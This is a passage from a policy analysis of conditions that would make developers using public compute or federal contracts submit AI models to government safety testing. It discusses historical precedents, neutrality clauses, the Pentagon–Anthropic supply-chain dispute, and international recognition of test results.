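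The conditions that survived in 2025, including the foreign-influence rules, the security plans and CAISI's work on hacking, had a clear link to national security. In June 2026, the same administration returned to testing models before release when Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review that covers only hacking. A future testing clause would probably last longer if its drafters presented it as protection against foreign spies and attacks on American networks.

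Justifying the clause on security grounds would narrow the test, because the risk that a model evades control is harder to explain to a defence committee than a cyber attack. Security officials also tend to classify their methods and results, so a developer would know less about the standard it had to meet. A drafter could use the security argument to win support for the clause and still list the other risks in Schedule A, so that a later government could choose to test for them.

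**Separation from disputed terms.** The 2025 order listed testing alongside hourly clean-power matching, and the White House cited climate requirements as a reason for revoking the whole order. A separate order on testing would have forced Trump's officials to make a decision about testing itself. They might still have revoked it, perhaps sooner, since a short order with a title like "safety testing for AI" would have been an easy target in January 2025. But it would have given the institute's supporters in the Commerce Department something specific to defend.

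A new government can do most of this only before the leases are signed. Biden's order gave departments until the end of June 2025 to choose companies, more than five months after he left office. If the order had come out a year earlier with the same timetable, the departments would have chosen companies by the end of June 2024 and had almost seven months to sign leases before Trump took office.

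## What precedent such bargains would set

A testing clause can influence later rules even after a new president revokes it, because other drafters can copy its wording and other testers can use its methods. Supporters can argue that contract terms become models for legislation, that running the tests improves methods and builds trust, and that developers get used to government review. Opponents can reply that a government used to attaching conditions to AI will go on to attach worse ones.

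### From contract terms to general law

American car safety is an example of a purchasing condition that became a general rule. In 1964 Congress passed Public Law 88-515, which required cars bought by the federal government to meet safety standards. The next year the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, published 17 standards for features such as padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Carmakers could decline to meet the standards if they gave up federal sales.

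In September 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which covered new cars regardless of who bought them. It required officials to issue the first standards in less than five months and to base them on existing standards, including the GSA's. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors had already put the new steering columns in their 1967 models by the time the general standards took effect in January 1968.

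Congress passed the 1966 Act after road deaths had reached about 50,000 a year and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had turned the industry's record into a scandal. The purchasing rules did not cause the Act, but they gave officials a text to start from and some evidence that manufacturers could comply. A testing condition could help in the same way. Its definition of release, notice period and list of what testers receive would fit into a statute with few changes, though a trigger of 70,000 GPU hours on a public machine would not.

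Cars were an easy case because the government bought much the same ones as everyone else. A language model trained on Isambard-AI has much less in common with a frontier model, so a successful scheme at Bristol would show lawmakers that start-ups can operate under the terms, but would give them little evidence about whether Anthropic could.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services that US agencies use, is only limited evidence that a condition on government business will grow into a general rule. It began in 2011 as a White House policy and became more durable in 2022, when Congress wrote it into law. But the law still concerns only what federal agencies use, so a cloud company with no federal customers can ignore it.

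Genetic engineering is a closer precedent for public compute, because the safety condition was attached to research funding. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments, which laboratories had to follow to keep their NIH grants. The next year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Bills in Congress to do the same nationally failed in 1977 and 1978, as scientists lobbied against them and came to believe the risks were smaller than they had feared. A funding condition can therefore serve as a template for a law, but passing the law still requires political support.

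### Methods, trust and habit

The claim about methods is the most convincing of the three. An institute that tests models on a public machine can examine a model first through queries alone and then with full access to its parameters, and measure how much the queries missed. Frontier companies have less reason to allow that experiment.

The institute could also find out how often its screening fails by fully testing a random sample of the models that pass. In the earlier estimate, 30 of 40 models a year passed the screening. Testing five of those 30 would take another 200 tester-weeks a year. If none of the 15 models tested over three years turned out to be dangerous, the institute could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 18 per cent of passing models were dangerous. This would be slow and expensive, but without such checks nobody would know the failure rate.

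Trust is harder to measure, and the limited evidence isn't encouraging. Anthropic had worked with UK AISI for years, but that good relationship mattered less than its relations with a more powerful government. In September 2026, after a request from the White House, it launched a model without submitting it to AISI.

Some evidence supports the claim about habit. In 1980 the NIH added a voluntary scheme to its DNA guidelines, and private companies with no grants to lose registered their work under it. They had other reasons to register, such as avoiding legislation, and many of their scientists had come from university laboratories that already followed the guidelines. Researchers who move from a public machine to a frontier company could similarly bring the habit of testing with them. However, the developers who most need the habit are also the most likely to rent chips elsewhere and never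 acquire it.

Developers could also get so used to accepting whatever conditions a government attaches to its help that they accept demands unrelated to safety.

### The neutrality order

The US government has already put such a demand into AI contracts through Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order against "woke AI". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), warns in its opening section that ideological biases in AI models can distort the accuracy of their output.

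The White House budget director turned the order into contract terms that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set two requirements for any language model an agency buys. It must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

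The vendor must supply at least its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model was made and evaluated, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also request the results of bias tests, details of content filters, and a list of changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. Vought told agencies to make the relevant duties material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order also makes a vendor that breaks the terms liable for the cost of removing its model, according to *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025).

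The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a model neutrality clause that binds subcontractors at every tier. On this point it is better drafted than Biden's testing clause, which did not cover the companies that would have rented computing time from a leaseholder. For now, the department has excluded its management and operating contracts, under which most of its national laboratories run, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

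Experts quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) warned of consequences for free speech. The burden on developers so far looks fairly light, because they already publish much of the minimum paperwork, Vought advised agencies not to demand model weights where possible, and his memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. A buyer also has a legitimate interest in how a product answers the buyer's staff.

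A government that supplies compute has a weaker claim to that interest, because the developer will sell the model to other people. If officials added neutrality to the tests for models trained on public machines, they would gain influence over the answers a private product gives the public. They would only need to add one line to a list of risks, though in the United States the change would face constitutional limits. CAISI already has a similar task. As Lee and colleagues noted, the AI Action Plan recommended that it study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. That research is reasonable, but a later government could use the same methods on American models.

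### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was negotiating with Anthropic over a new deployment of Anthropic's model Claude. The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

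The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military.

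Hegseth made designations under two statutes, as Parloff explained, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They have disagreed.

| | District court, Northern California | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by two votes to one |
| Main reasons | The government was punishing criticism, gave Anthropic no chance to respond first, and had no basis for expecting sabotage | Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations |
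| What followed | The ruling was still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a company that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose the sort of risk that justifies a ban under the law. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is unlawful and the other stands.

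The department's case is stronger than Hegseth's methods suggest. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, argued that a company may decline the military's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The California court partly agreed, since it left the department free to choose another supplier. But AFPI's argument does not justify making contractors stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

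The government's bargaining power came mostly from the threat of exclusion. Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. In the California case, the government did not rebut evidence that the measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the agreement's value. After the appeals court's ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by attorneys in Law360, advised contractors to assess whether to drop the company's products entirely.

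Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers and could afford two lawsuits. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller company's losses would look even more contained to a court, and a start-up that depended on Isambard-AI might not survive the wait for a ruling.

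Anthropic's good record with the government did not protect it either. The department had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force, after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no documented concern about supply-chain risk before the February order. This is more evidence against the claim that repeated government review builds lasting trust.

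The department's preferred contract term has also spread. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Within weeks, the GSA drafted its own clause for civilian agencies, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and would override a vendor's conflicting terms. The GSA later revised the draft and took comments until August. The new version caps liability and protects trade secrets but keeps the neutrality duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

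Agencies can copy contract terms from one another much faster than those terms can become law. A future lease of federal land could easily include the same licence. Biden's infrastructure order had already asked leaseholders to give the government access to their models for national-security work, so trading land for use of a model is not an idea confined to one political party.

### Keeping other demands out

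A drafter can reduce this danger by making the list of tested risks a closed one. The list suggested earlier for long leases was a minimum, to stop a later government from testing too little. The same list can also be a maximum:

> The Institute shall test a Covered Model only for the risks in Schedule A. It shall not score the political, moral or religious opinions in a model's answers. The Department may add a risk for new awards after publishing its evidence and an independent reviewer's opinion. It shall not withdraw compute because of the Recipient's public statements or its terms of use.

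The drawback is that testers would have to ignore a danger that nobody foresaw when the developer signed. That hardly matters for an award that lasts a few months, since the next award can use a longer list, but a ten-year lease would need a way to add risks during its term, with the same evidence and review.

Some entries in the schedule need careful wording. UK AISI studies how strongly models can sway people's views, which is a real risk, but an entry for "political manipulation" would let officials penalise opinions they disliked. The schedule could instead refer to how far a model can shift people's opinions, in any direction, when a user instructs it to. This would measure the model's ability to persuade without judging the opinions in its own answers.

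If the criteria were published, a developer could tell when a demand was new. The Federation of American Scientists, in its proposals for voluntary review of frontier models, wanted NIST to publish the qualifications for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. It also proposed independent assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's national-security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres can take little outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP.

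These centres can resist pressure from a developer, but they would not be independent of the Defense Department, which sponsors the ones that the Federation named. A company in Anthropic's position needs a reviewer who can tell the department that it is wrong. A university panel or a foreign institute might do that better, though neither would easily get access to classified tests.

Formal separation also fails if officials ignore it. Defense Department regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before any designation under the first statute. The assessment of Anthropic came from a different under secretary, Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. The day after the designation became final, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The developer should therefore be able to enforce any safeguard in a compute agreement,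 for example by keeping its allocation while a court or arbitrator decides whether a demand falls outside Schedule A. Such a safeguard would not stop another agency from using other powers, but it would keep the testing clause out of that kind of dispute.

### Testing across borders

If several governments adopted testing conditions, a developer that used public machines in more than one country could face several tests of the same model. The start-up in the earlier example expected a full test to cost it $850,000, including $500,000 from a month's delay. If Britain, the EU and Canada each ran their own test, one after another, the cost would be about $2.55 million. Running the tests at the same time would cut that to about $1.55 million. If the three governments accepted one another's results, the cost would stay at $850,000, and two institutes would each save 40 tester-weeks.

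Security testing of ordinary computer products suggests how far governments might go in accepting one another's safety tests. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which began in 1998, more than 30 countries accept certificates from one another's approved schemes. In 2014 they limited this recognition mostly to basic levels of testing and to requirements they had written together. A government that needs a more demanding evaluation can still insist on its own.

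Testing of AI models could well divide in the same way. Governments have little strategic reason to test a small foreign start-up's model themselves, and their institutes have already agreed some guidance on good practice. They have more reason to test frontier models themselves. In 2026, for example, the American government wanted to test American models before the British did. Classified tests make it even harder for governments to recognise each other's results, because one government cannot check the quality of a test that another keeps secret.

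Countries would find it easier to recognise each other's measurements than each other's decisions. Britain could accept a Canadian finding that a model completed a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten, then apply its own threshold for deciding how to respond. The two countries' figures would be comparable only if both tested with similar levels of access and made enough attempts. UK AISI and CAISI got comparable figures for Kimi K3 by testing it together, though it helped that the model belonged to neither country.

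The institutes also test for different things. A British test that covered hacking, weapons and evasion of human control could satisfy an American programme that required only the first two, but an American test limited to those two could not replace the British one. Political tests would be a bigger problem. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese city that gives start-ups compute vouchers could make a test of those values a condition of the voucher, citing American neutrality clauses as a precedent. A closed list of risks would let other governments recognise a Chinese hacking test without also accepting a test of a model's politics.

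### Testing the weaker models

The remaining objection is that a government could test modest models trained on public machines, announce that it had AI under supervision, and leave the strongest models alone. A minister could truthfully say that the institute had tested every model trained on public compute that scored above the published level. Few voters would know that the largest open access award provides about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

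The strongest models get more testing than the objection suggests, since both institutes already examine many of them. But they do so by invitation, and a compute scheme would not change that. It could also take testers away from these models. The 440 tester-weeks a year in the earlier estimate would be enough for 11 full tests of frontier models.

Supporters can reply that a working small scheme is easier to extend than a proposal. The history of car safety supports them, since officials could hardly have issued national standards within five months of the 1966 Act if they had started from scratch. The DNA guidelines are evidence against this view. As laboratories worked under the guidelines without serious accidents, Congress had less reason to pass a law, and the NIH relaxed the rules. That was probably right for DNA, where the danger proved smaller than people had feared. With AI, a run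 of harmless results from start-ups' models would be very weak evidence that a frontier model was safe, but it might still reassure legislators.

The programme can make that mistake less likely by publishing, alongside its own results, a list of the frontier models that companies released that year without a government test. It should also have its own budget for testers, which would be small compared with the cost of the machines. If the Treasury would not fund that budget, UK AISI would do better to keep its testers on frontier models.
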